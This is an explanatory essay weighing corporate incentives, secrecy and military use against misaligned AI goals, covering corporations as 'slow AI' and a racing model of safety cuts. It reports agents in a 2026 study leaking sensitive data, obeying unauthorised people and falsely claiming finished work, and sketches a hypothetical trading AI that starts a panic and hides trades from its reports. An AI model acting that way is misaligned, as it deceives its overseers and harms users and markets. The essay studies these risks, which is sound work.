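# Whether profit, secrecy and military use make AI more dangerous than misaligned goals do

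## The two views and the terms they use

People who think artificial intelligence (AI) could do very great harm disagree about where the harm would come from. The *institutional view* is that the greater danger comes from the incentives of AI's owners (firms, states and armed forces), which AI would let them act on at a larger scale. The *alignment view* is that the greater danger comes from AI systems that act on goals their makers did not intend.

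The dispute drew wide public attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, resigned on 8 September and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on laboratories and governments to cooperate in pacing the most advanced work. Franzen (2026) recounts these events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but he worries less about AI killing humanity than about people using it to oppress and kill one another.

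### Who holds the institutional view

Ongweso (2023) sets out the institutional view in The Nation's *AI Doesn't Pose an Existential Risk—but Silicon Valley Does*. He was answering a one-sentence petition, signed by more than 350 executives, engineers and researchers, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a "societal-scale" risk. Ongweso argued that the industry itself is such a risk because it is deeply hostile to democracy, and its search for profit turns that hostility into surveillance tools, spyware and weapons that the public has almost no chance to refuse. In his view, regulation cannot remove the hostility or the profit motive, because both go back to the beginnings of computing.

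The argument depends most on that last claim, which has the least support, since an industry's origins do not determine whether law can restrain it now. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, treats similar complaints as problems of capitalism that AI makes worse. It proposes familiar remedies: antitrust enforcement, taxes on profits, and making companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI.

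*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) includes a more guarded version of this view. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing AI agents, programs built on language models that can send e-mail, edit files and run commands. The agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed people who had no authority over them, and in several cases reported finishing work that they had not done. Yet the paper's ethics statement sets out an "alternative ethical perspective", on which the most urgent harms come from powerful states and companies that deploy AI deliberately, under competitive, profit-driven or geopolitical incentives. On this perspective, how likely a harm is today should count alongside how bad the worst case would be. This position is compatible with thinking misaligned AI possible, so it is harder to refute than Ongweso's flat denial that any existential threat exists.

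Commentators writing in autumn 2026 divide along the same line. Johnstone (2026) argues in *The Real Danger Of AI* that the biggest threat is "the same oligarchs and empire managers as usual", and she considers military use of AI the most likely route to extinction. Gyges (2026) goes further in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, arguing that rogue AI does not exist because people can unplug the systems they have, but that AI companies are "reasonably dangerous". In the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, Alex de Waal, who studies war and famine, accepts that there is reason to fear AI but sees more reason to fear the people who control it.

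Several of these critics also object to how the debate is framed. Ahmadzai (2026) argues in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* that talk of AI "going rogue" shifts blame for bad protocols and unchecked competition from the company to the machine. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the fear of extinction is mainly an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power and from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from personal data. These critics may be right about who gains from the fear, but a warning that benefits a company can still be correct.

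### Who holds the alignment view

The worry behind the alignment view is much older than the AI companies. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose informal writings started the current discussion after 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea systematically, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has since taken it up. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligent system goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. *Superintelligence* here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

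Nate Soares, an AI researcher and author, belongs on the same list. In September 2026, the news outlet Zeteo published his essay arguing that the threat is real. A day later, it published a reply by the technology critic Paris Marx (2026), *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. According to the reply's subtitle, the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies.

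### Goals, intentions and incentives

*Misaligned goals* are aims an AI system pursues that its developers and users did not intend. The word "goal" need not imply a mind. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, use such language only to describe what they can observe an agent doing, and make no claim about inner experience. This usage answers part of Ahmadzai's complaint that the industry humanises its products, but it does not address his concern about blame-shifting.

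A system has *intent alignment* when it tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not what the operator wants is good. Perfect intent alignment would therefore not weaken the institutional view, and might strengthen it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned artificial general intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that an aligned system could too if people misused it. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches would not.

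*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes misalignment in its abstract as the pursuit of outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever the developer intended. A dictator's perfectly obedient surveillance system is misaligned by that definition, but it is aligned by the narrower one, which ties alignment to intent and treats the dictator as the danger. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about such a system and still classify it under opposite views. Only the narrower definition keeps the two dangers distinct.

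*Institutional incentives* are the rewards and penalties that steer what an organisation does, such as profit, market share, budgets and military advantage. The term covers more than capitalism. A state laboratory has no shareholders, but it has a budget to defend and perhaps a foreign rival, and the Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without any private industry to profit from them. Nor does the term imply that the people inside are wicked. (Some critics go a step further and compare the corporation itself to a misaligned machine.)

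*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with planning emergency responses, adopts that definition. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so the term isn't limited to the alignment view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes routes such as people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system and AI systems slowly gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control and that the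 evidence could not yet show how the risk would grow.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when recovery is impossible. They count a stable totalitarian regime that cannot be removed as existential. A defender of the institutional view can therefore argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without assuming that any machine disobeys.

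### Four ways to ruin a market

In 2019 most discussions of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their example of what this misses is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent though contested reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced states into quick, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them, yet they helped to spread the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural risk and compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

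*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, later split the accident category in two. It defines a mistake as harm the system did not know its outputs would cause, and misalignment as harm the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely, so that it includes a bias that training has made instinctive. The split makes four kinds of risk in total, and one event can illustrate them all. Suppose that a fund's AI trading system floods a market with sell orders and prices collapse.

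| Kind of risk | Why the market collapsed | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The owner had bet on a crash and ordered the system to cause one. | Laws and access rules that stop such an owner |
| Accident | The system misread a price feed and sold everything at a hundredth of its value. | Testing, and a cap on the size of orders |
| Misalignment | Training rewarded recorded profit. The system had learned that panics pay, so it started one and kept the trades out of its reports. | Better training, and monitoring that does not rely on the system's own reports |
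| Structural risk | Every rival fund ran a similar system. Each sold as prices fell, a sensible move for each fund alone, and the selling fed on itself. | Rules for the whole market, since removing one fund's system would have changed little |

The last row gives the test for a structural risk: the harm would still occur if one person's conduct or one system's alignment were changed. Nobody in particular is at fault. The alignment view is a claim about the third row. The institutional view draws on the first and fourth rows, and often on the second, because incentives also determine how much testing a company does.

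Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018 illustrates this. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the case an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe relate that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

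Read literally, the DeepMind scheme leaves out the case most important to the institutional view, in which a developer builds a harmful system for its own purposes or an army uses one with the developer's approval. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, so this case is not misuse. It is not misalignment, because the system obeys, and if one organisation could have prevented the harm by acting differently, the risk is not structural either. Shah and colleagues do say that their areas overlap and do not cover everything. They also leave structural risks out of their plan, arguing that a developer can do little about problems that need new norms or institutions. Grey and Segerie's definition of misuse suits the dispute better, since it names states and corporations among the possible culprits.

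### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh also distinguishes catastrophes by the path they take. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system acting against humanity, causes extinction or irreversible decline. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, each survivable, build up and interact, wearing down society's resilience until a modest shock causes permanent collapse. She imagines a 2040 in which forged media have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. This thought experiment shows that the accumulative path is coherent, but judging how likely it is would take other evidence.

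Kasirzadeh is partly trying to reconcile researchers who worry about extinction with those who study AI's social harms. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google to speak about the risk of extinction, said in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the social harms that ethics researchers study could add up to an existential risk.

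Misaligned AI and institutions can each do harm suddenly or gradually. Johnstone's war between nuclear powers would be sudden and would not require an AI to disobey anyone. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a gradual loss of control with no single dramatic moment. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI working as intended, with no villain involved, gradually corrodes liberal democracy just by amplifying trends already under way, above all the concentration of capital.

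### Why profit, secrecy and military use go together

Profit, secrecy and military use each have a separate role in the institutional argument. Profit gives a company a motive to release a system early, because the company collects the revenue while other people may bear much of the harm. This motive alone is little evidence that AI is dangerous, because most industries seek profit and many are tolerably safe. Gyges points to airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants, which basically work as long as someone is watching them. The argument therefore also has to explain why nobody is watching AI companies, and the explanation it gives is secrecy. Cook, in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, calls each AI firm "a black box" and observes that no government agency is responsible for investigating AI failures the way one would investigate a plane crash.

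Military use makes AI errors more serious, because they can lose a war rather than a customer. Johnstone cites a CNN report that American aircraft were already in the air to attack a Chinese ship, based on intelligence that an AI system had made up, before human analysts caught the mistake. Military work also reinforces the other two conditions, because it brings contracts and official secrecy.

Someone who holds the alignment view can agree with nearly all of this. A rushed developer tests less, a secretive one can hide a bad result, and a misaligned system is more dangerous if it controls weapons. Grey and Segerie therefore treat competitive pressure and corporate indifference as amplifiers that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

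Many researchers accept both dangers and disagree only about how to rank them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do so explicitly. Cook blames billionaires in his title but still thinks it wise to assume that a superintelligence would care no more for people than people do for ants. A 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, warns the left against dismissing loss of control as science fiction "while the industry treats superintelligence as a business plan". Ongweso and Gyges support their claims about companies better than their denials about machines, and the institutional view does not depend on those denials.

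Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. These clusters don't quite match the two views compared here, since a person who thinks AI is controllable may fear whoever controls it for that reason. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a statement that people holding either view could agree with.

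## Whether corporations already behave like misaligned machines

Some people who hold the institutional view say that corporations are already the kind of machine people fear AI will become. They argue that a company seeks growth much as a misaligned AI would seek its goal, and ignores whatever else people value. Some writers conclude from this comparison that fear of AI is misplaced, while others conclude that there is more reason to fear it.

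### From Wiener to "slow AI"

The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew the comparison in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He was discussing a governing machine that the French cleric Père Dubarle had imagined. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The real danger, he wrote, was that a person or group might use it to increase their control over everyone else.

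A few pages later Wiener gave a different warning, drawn from two stories. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. A machine that cannot learn is dangerous in this way, because it follows its instructions literally. In the *One Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a bottle and lets out an angry djinnee. A machine that learns is more like the djinnee, since nothing obliges it to decide as people would. Wiener then applied both stories to "machines of flesh and blood", by which he meant bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. In his account, an organisation that uses people as cogs is a machine even though its cogs are alive.

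Wiener therefore held something like both views, and used the comparison to extend a warning about machines to organisations. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, used it to shift attention from robots to corporations. He considered the risk of a robot takeover very small, and argued that corporations are artificial agents that already share the planet with people, and that society still has to define their rights and responsibilities.

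Two science fiction writers popularised the comparison between corporations and misaligned AI in December 2017. Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies already behave like this. The strawberry picker lacks insight, by which he meant the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. The people who run companies presumably have that ability, but capitalism does not reward them for using it and leads them to accept the market's judgement of what is good in place of their own. In one of his examples, Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

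In the same month, Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, compared them to the *paperclip maximiser*, a hypothetical AI that would turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Companies have many different official goals, from brewing beer to selling insurance, but they all have to pursue revenue, because a company without it goes bankrupt or is taken over by a larger one. Stross called this an example of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. Companies mostly earn their revenue by selling things, but sometimes they lobby or bribe officials to change the rules in their favour.

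His main example was the car. He argued that car makers, together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, form a paperclip-maximising ecosystem that kills about 1.25 million people a year in accidents. The deaths are real, but they do not show that these industries are maximising anything. People also buy cars to get around, and people would die on the roads under state ownership too.

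### Two arguments from one comparison

Chiang's essay contains two arguments that readers often treat as one. In one, the *projection argument*, Chiang explained the fear of AI by the character of the people who have it. He argued that technology billionaires pursue growth without restraint, and so imagine a superintelligence that does the same. He thought their fear was probably genuine, whereas some of the critics in the previous section accuse them of inventing the danger to distract the public. As evidence, he pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, who had as much to gain from a distraction as anyone, was complacent about AI. But he concluded that the fear came from their inability to see moderation as a virtue, and not from a real threat.

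The *precedent argument* starts from the same comparison but leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Society failed to align corporations with the public good, so it should expect to fail with AI as well. Someone who accepts this argument should worry more about AI, rather than less as the projection argument implies. Chiang found it ironic that people proposed to make AI "friendly" when society had never managed to make companies behave ethically, but he did not infer that efforts to align AI would fail too.

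In his talk, Stross relied mostly on the precedent argument, using the history of companies to forecast how AI will behave and how well laws will restrain it. Boing Boing (2017) reported that he, like Chiang, thought business leaders were projecting their fears of their own companies onto computers. He did call Musk's alarm about AI "curiously mirror-blind", but most of the talk is not about that idea.

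That history is not bleak enough to support the precedent argument. In the 1930s, brakes on all four wheels were optional. Seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars still had no crumple zones in the early 1970s. Regulation changed this, as Stross himself says, so society did align the car industry to some extent. It took decades, though, and Stross describes two ways in which regulation fails. Regulators can be captured, when the experts they recruit from an industry go on serving it, and they can act too late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but it arrived in 2011, when websites had many other ways to track people. When the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service, the company was eight years old and had spread around the world.

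Companies can therefore be corrected, but slowly and usually after they have done damage. This works as long as the damage is survivable and the company does not change faster than the law. Stross expected AI to change faster than the law. He did not expect self-directing AI systems "any time now", and that forecast has held up less well than the rest of his talk. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested in 2026 already carried out tasks on their own, though not always the tasks their owners wanted.

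The precedent argument also has a gap. Engineers can test ten thousand copies of an AI system before releasing it, and retrain it over a weekend if it misbehaves. Nobody can do either with a company, so the technical problem might be easier for AI. Chiang himself says that society "did nothing" to align Facebook and Amazon. That failure to try is some evidence that governments will neglect AI as well, but it is hardly evidence about whether people who do try can align AI.

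### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Chiang in January 2018 in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted the comparison and extended it, arguing that evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for getting elected, and that a superintelligence would be one more non-human optimiser. Such a system may contain full knowledge of what people value and still not act on it. Alexander pointed out that the people who make up Facebook know that users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but that the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

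Alexander rejected the inference that a feared thing is unreal because it resembles something that already exists. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and one could say that stars are the *real* fusion plants, but it would not follow that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. The projection argument fails for the same reason. A resemblance between a feared thing and the person who fears it is easy to find and does not show whether the thing exists. Alexander had seen the same mistake in psychiatry. A patient says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist decides that she is the one who hates them, and the husband turns out to be abusing them.

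Alexander also disputed the history, saying that the theory came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Wiener's djinnee supports him, as does a later article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in which Wiener warned that machines work so fast that human criticism of them may come too late to matter. People who worried about AI had also made the comparison with corporations themselves. *The UFAI among us*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of alignment took place, called corporations an unfriendly AI with humans as its components. Chiang could still answer that Silicon Valley took up this fear rather than another because it looked familiar. That may well explain why the fear became popular, but it doesn't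 show that the fear is mistaken.

### The rejoinder

Several readers replied under Alexander's post that he had missed Chiang's point. One of them, komponisto, wrote that Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. On this reading, Alexander had refuted an argument against AI risk that Chiang never made. Another reader, danielsodash, wanted people to worry about both capitalism and AI, and especially about "capitalism running away with AI".

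The rejoinder is about half right. Most of Chiang's essay is about companies, and what he says about Uber's loans or Google's market power would hold even if nobody had ever thought of superintelligence. But his statement that "we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division" is a claim about AI, and his evidence for it was thin. He pointed out that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go better than anyone, were of no use to a robot in a kitchen.

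A second complaint was that Alexander had not answered Chiang on the substance. Alexander replied that he would if Chiang "gets around to making an object level argument", meaning one about AI itself rather than the people who fear it. A reader called Sniffnoy then found one in Chiang's claim that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could as well be a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on abstruse theorems. In response, petealexharris wrote that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it takes a lack of imagination to suppose that most of them would be safe. MrBubu added that a powerful enough mathematician would want the atoms in people's bodies to build itself a bigger brain. MrBubu's reply assumes instrumental convergence, so it will not convince anyone who doubts that claim.

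Chiang later made the direct argument that Alexander had asked for. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he found that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI programs design ever better versions of themselves, seems less plausible the more closely one looks at its assumptions. He also told Klein that most fears of technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use it, which could be true even if he is wrong about an intelligence explosion.

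### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

Another of Alexander's readers, Nornagest, objected that only motivated reasoning could single out corporations from all the other systems that treat people this way. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a broader comparison in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for The Economist in June 2023. The essay takes up an internet joke that depicts a large language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. As Farrell explained in Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), Lovecraft's shoggoths were slaves that revolted against their makers, so the joke implies that language models may do the same. He and Shalizi answer that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries and call them the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy.

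They mean that all of these process information, taking in more knowledge than any person could hold and producing a simplification that people can use. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which Farrell and Shalizi wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices as an example. A builder who sees the price of copper rise will use less of it without having to know that a mine has closed. A bureaucracy's categories also simplify information, as does a language model when it condenses an enormous quantity of text. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, likewise applies the phrase "slow-AI" to markets, bureaucracies and democracies.

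Chiang and Stross describe the corporation as an agent with goals and liken it to an imagined AI with goals. Farrell and Shalizi instead liken existing AI to markets, and deny that it is an agent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If they are right, misaligned goals cannot be the main danger, because there are no such goals. The remaining harm is the kind the essay ascribes to markets and bureaucracies, which help people act together on a vast scale but seem monstrous to those harmed by the power they create. This argument gives less support than Chiang's to critics who blame capitalism in particular, because it also applies to ministries and parliaments.

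The description fits a question-answering model better than one that runs a long task by itself. It may also define "agent" too strictly. A bureaucracy has no motives of its own, but it can still work steadily against the purpose a government created it for. An AI system could do the same, and that would be enough to meet the definition of misaligned goals used here.

### Where the comparison fails

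Yudkowsky's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, written for the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the most careful case against the comparison. It compares real companies with a paperclip maximiser and finds several differences that affect how dangerous each would be.

**People can refuse.** A company consists of people with their own interests and consciences. Even a tobacco company's staff might refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them. Executives also fear prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the profit would go mostly to the shareholders, while the people who arranged the murder would bear the legal risk. And an employee who is afraid to refuse may still talk to a journalist.

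A company's need for human staff is a strong reason to doubt that it would exterminate humanity, but only a weak reason to expect it to avoid lesser harms. Tobacco companies never had much trouble finding staff to sell cigarettes. Few employees refuse when the harm is gradual and falls on strangers, and each of them contributes only a small part of it. Wiener had this in mind when he wrote of people as cogs.

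**Companies are slow.** A thousand employees can do more work than one, but they cannot work through a single chain of thought a thousand times faster. Arbital notes that a company has no basic speed advantage over the people in it, and that the governments, rivals and customers around it act at the same speed and are at least as clever. An AI could act before any of them could respond. Stross acknowledges the difference by calling companies "slow AI". This supports the precedent argument and weakens the claim that AI would be no worse than a company, because if regulators lag behind companies, they would lag further behind something faster.

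**Companies have no single goal.** Shareholders want returns, a manager wants promotion, and an executive may pass up a profitable deal for fear of a lawsuit. Stross agrees, and lists a company's goals as its official one, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Companies also do not pursue their own survival very well, whereas a paperclip maximiser would do anything to survive and keep making paperclips. By Stross's figures, a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 today.

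This difference is less certain than the others because the paperclip maximiser is hypothetical. Companies are unlike an AI with one fixed goal, but the AI systems people actually build may not have a single fixed goal either, and their goals could be as muddled as those of companies.

**Companies cannot copy themselves.** To grow, a company has to hire and train people, who then need meetings and memos to understand one another. Software is easy to copy, so a program can start another copy of itself whenever it has the computing power. Yudkowsky also assumes that the copies would cooperate perfectly. A program could instead use more computing power to build one larger mind, which a company cannot do by hiring more people.

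**Companies rarely out-think their best member**, though this depends on the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can each work on a part. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have let its strongest Go player choose the moves, and it would not have played much better than that player and would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov also won a chess game against "The World", a large crowd of opponents. Robert Miles makes the same point in a video, *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, contrasting rocket design with the computer game StarCraft.

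Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses Bostrom's distinction between superintelligences that are faster than people, those that think better, and those that are very powerful collectives. Companies come close only to the third kind. They can reorganise their staff but do little to improve the brains of the people they employ.

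Arbital concludes that saying "corporations are the real danger" derails the discussion unless the speaker has already shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely enough. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rest on the comparison alone, because a similarity between corporations and AI is no reason to rank AI as the lesser danger. Someone who ranks corporations first needs a separate reason, such as Chiang's later doubts about an intelligence explosion.

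### Companies that replace their staff with AI

Miles assumed in his comparison that companies do not use AI, because otherwise "the problem gets recursive". Companies do use AI, however, and most of the differences Yudkowsky identified depend on companies having human staff. In the spoken version of his talk, Stross said that companies keep employees only while they do the job more efficiently than software. Alexander had already discussed the subject in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). He called his scenario weird and admitted he had probably gone too far, but noted that many industries had already replaced workers with robots and that people had begun to discuss automating corporations themselves.

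The limit on thinking no longer holds for some tasks. By the end of 2017, Google owned AlphaGo Zero and could beat any human at Go. When software is better than the best person at a task, so is a company that runs it. The limit on copying also disappears, since a company with one good AI employee can run ten thousand copies for the price of the computing power. The limit on self-improvement loosens too, because a company can retrain software in ways it cannot retrain a brain.

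Companies would lose their slowness more gradually. A company that automates nine steps of a decision and leaves the tenth to a committee still moves at the committee's pace. But the committee slows the company down, so competition gives it a reason to abolish the committee. As employees leave, fewer people remain who could refuse an order, which weakens refusal as a check unless the developers have trained the AI to refuse as well.

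The effect on the muddle of goals is harder to predict. AI staff have no careers to protect and no fear of prison, so a company that relied on them might pursue profit more single-mindedly than any company has so far. But its owners could still disagree, and AI staff with misaligned goals would add purposes of their own. Rivals and governments could still restrain the company if they automated at a similar pace, though Stross's examples of regulatory lag give little reason to expect that of governments.

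These points are arguments rather than measurements. We can infer from them which differences between companies and misaligned machines depend on human staff, but not how quickly companies will do without those staff. If they do, the comparison will become more accurate than it was when Chiang and Stross made it. A company whose AI staff did exactly as they were told would be more like a paperclip maximiser than any company with human staff, even though every AI system in it had perfect intent alignment.

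## How profit and competition weaken safety

People who want AI to be safe can still have good business reasons to release a dangerous system. Suppose a developer could repair a fault in a new model by delaying its release for three months, which would cost the company $1 billion in sales. Releasing the model at once would cause $5 billion of harm on average, but courts would make the company pay for only $200 million of that. Economists call this a market failure, because the delay is worth it for society but would leave the company $800 million worse off.

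A company that delays a release for safety work may permanently lose customers to its rivals. If a rival sells those customers an equally faulty model, the public suffers much of the harm anyway, so the careful company has given up its market for very little. Grey and Segerie describe the result as a collective action problem. One company cuts its testing to get ahead, the others follow, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would like while keeping roughly the same market positions. This is *racing*, competition in which developers or states cut safety work in order not to fall behind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes teams that understand the difficulty of alignment and still move resources away from safety to beat a competitor.

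### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this reasoning mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random *capability* between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds its AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, s. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

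The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping rarely changes who wins.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

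In an example with two teams, e and µ both equal 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth s and a loss is worth nothing, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.01 × s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and a disaster is now 0.01 more likely in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team whenever s is above 0.5. Both teams settle at 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

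Both teams are worse off for choosing less than complete safety. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster, and each team's expected payoff would have been twice as high.

Now suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.5. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.3. If the leader were any safer, the other team could overtake it while still taking some precautions. At 0.3, the other team would have to drop every precaution to catch up, and disaster would then be certain if it won. The probability of disaster in this race is 70%. The average over all the leads that chance could produce is two-thirds.

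The equations give the following probabilities of disaster when the conditions change.

| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In one model of the race to build AI, more teams usually increase the danger, although the effect reverses when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows nothing about them has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. A team that knows it is weak can cut its precautions sharply, and a leader that sees a rival close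 behind will do the same. Armstrong and colleagues, who developed the model, add that keeping capabilities secret can damage the trust teams need to reduce their enmity.

Sharing the prize can reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added to the model a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the companies promise half and value the donated money as much as if they had won it themselves, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5, which moves two teams from the first row of the table to the third. Companies gain most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous. The promise would be hard to enforce, though, because the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

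These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, leaves out regulators and gives each team only one choice. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* disputed the first assumption, objecting that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. The model is useful because it shows that teams can rationally gamble with their own survival even when they understand the risk and mean no harm.

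*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that this gamble is rational. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that this gets the payoffs wrong, because racing raises risks that the racer also faces, its rewards may be smaller than they look, and it makes opponents more likely to race. But the teams in the model already count a disaster as their own loss, and they still cut safety when enmity is high. So the dispute is largely about how bad it would be to lose the race. For a company, coming second is better than human extinction, so an enmity of 1 is an extreme assumption for anyone in the industry who takes extinction seriously.

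### Experiments on models and people

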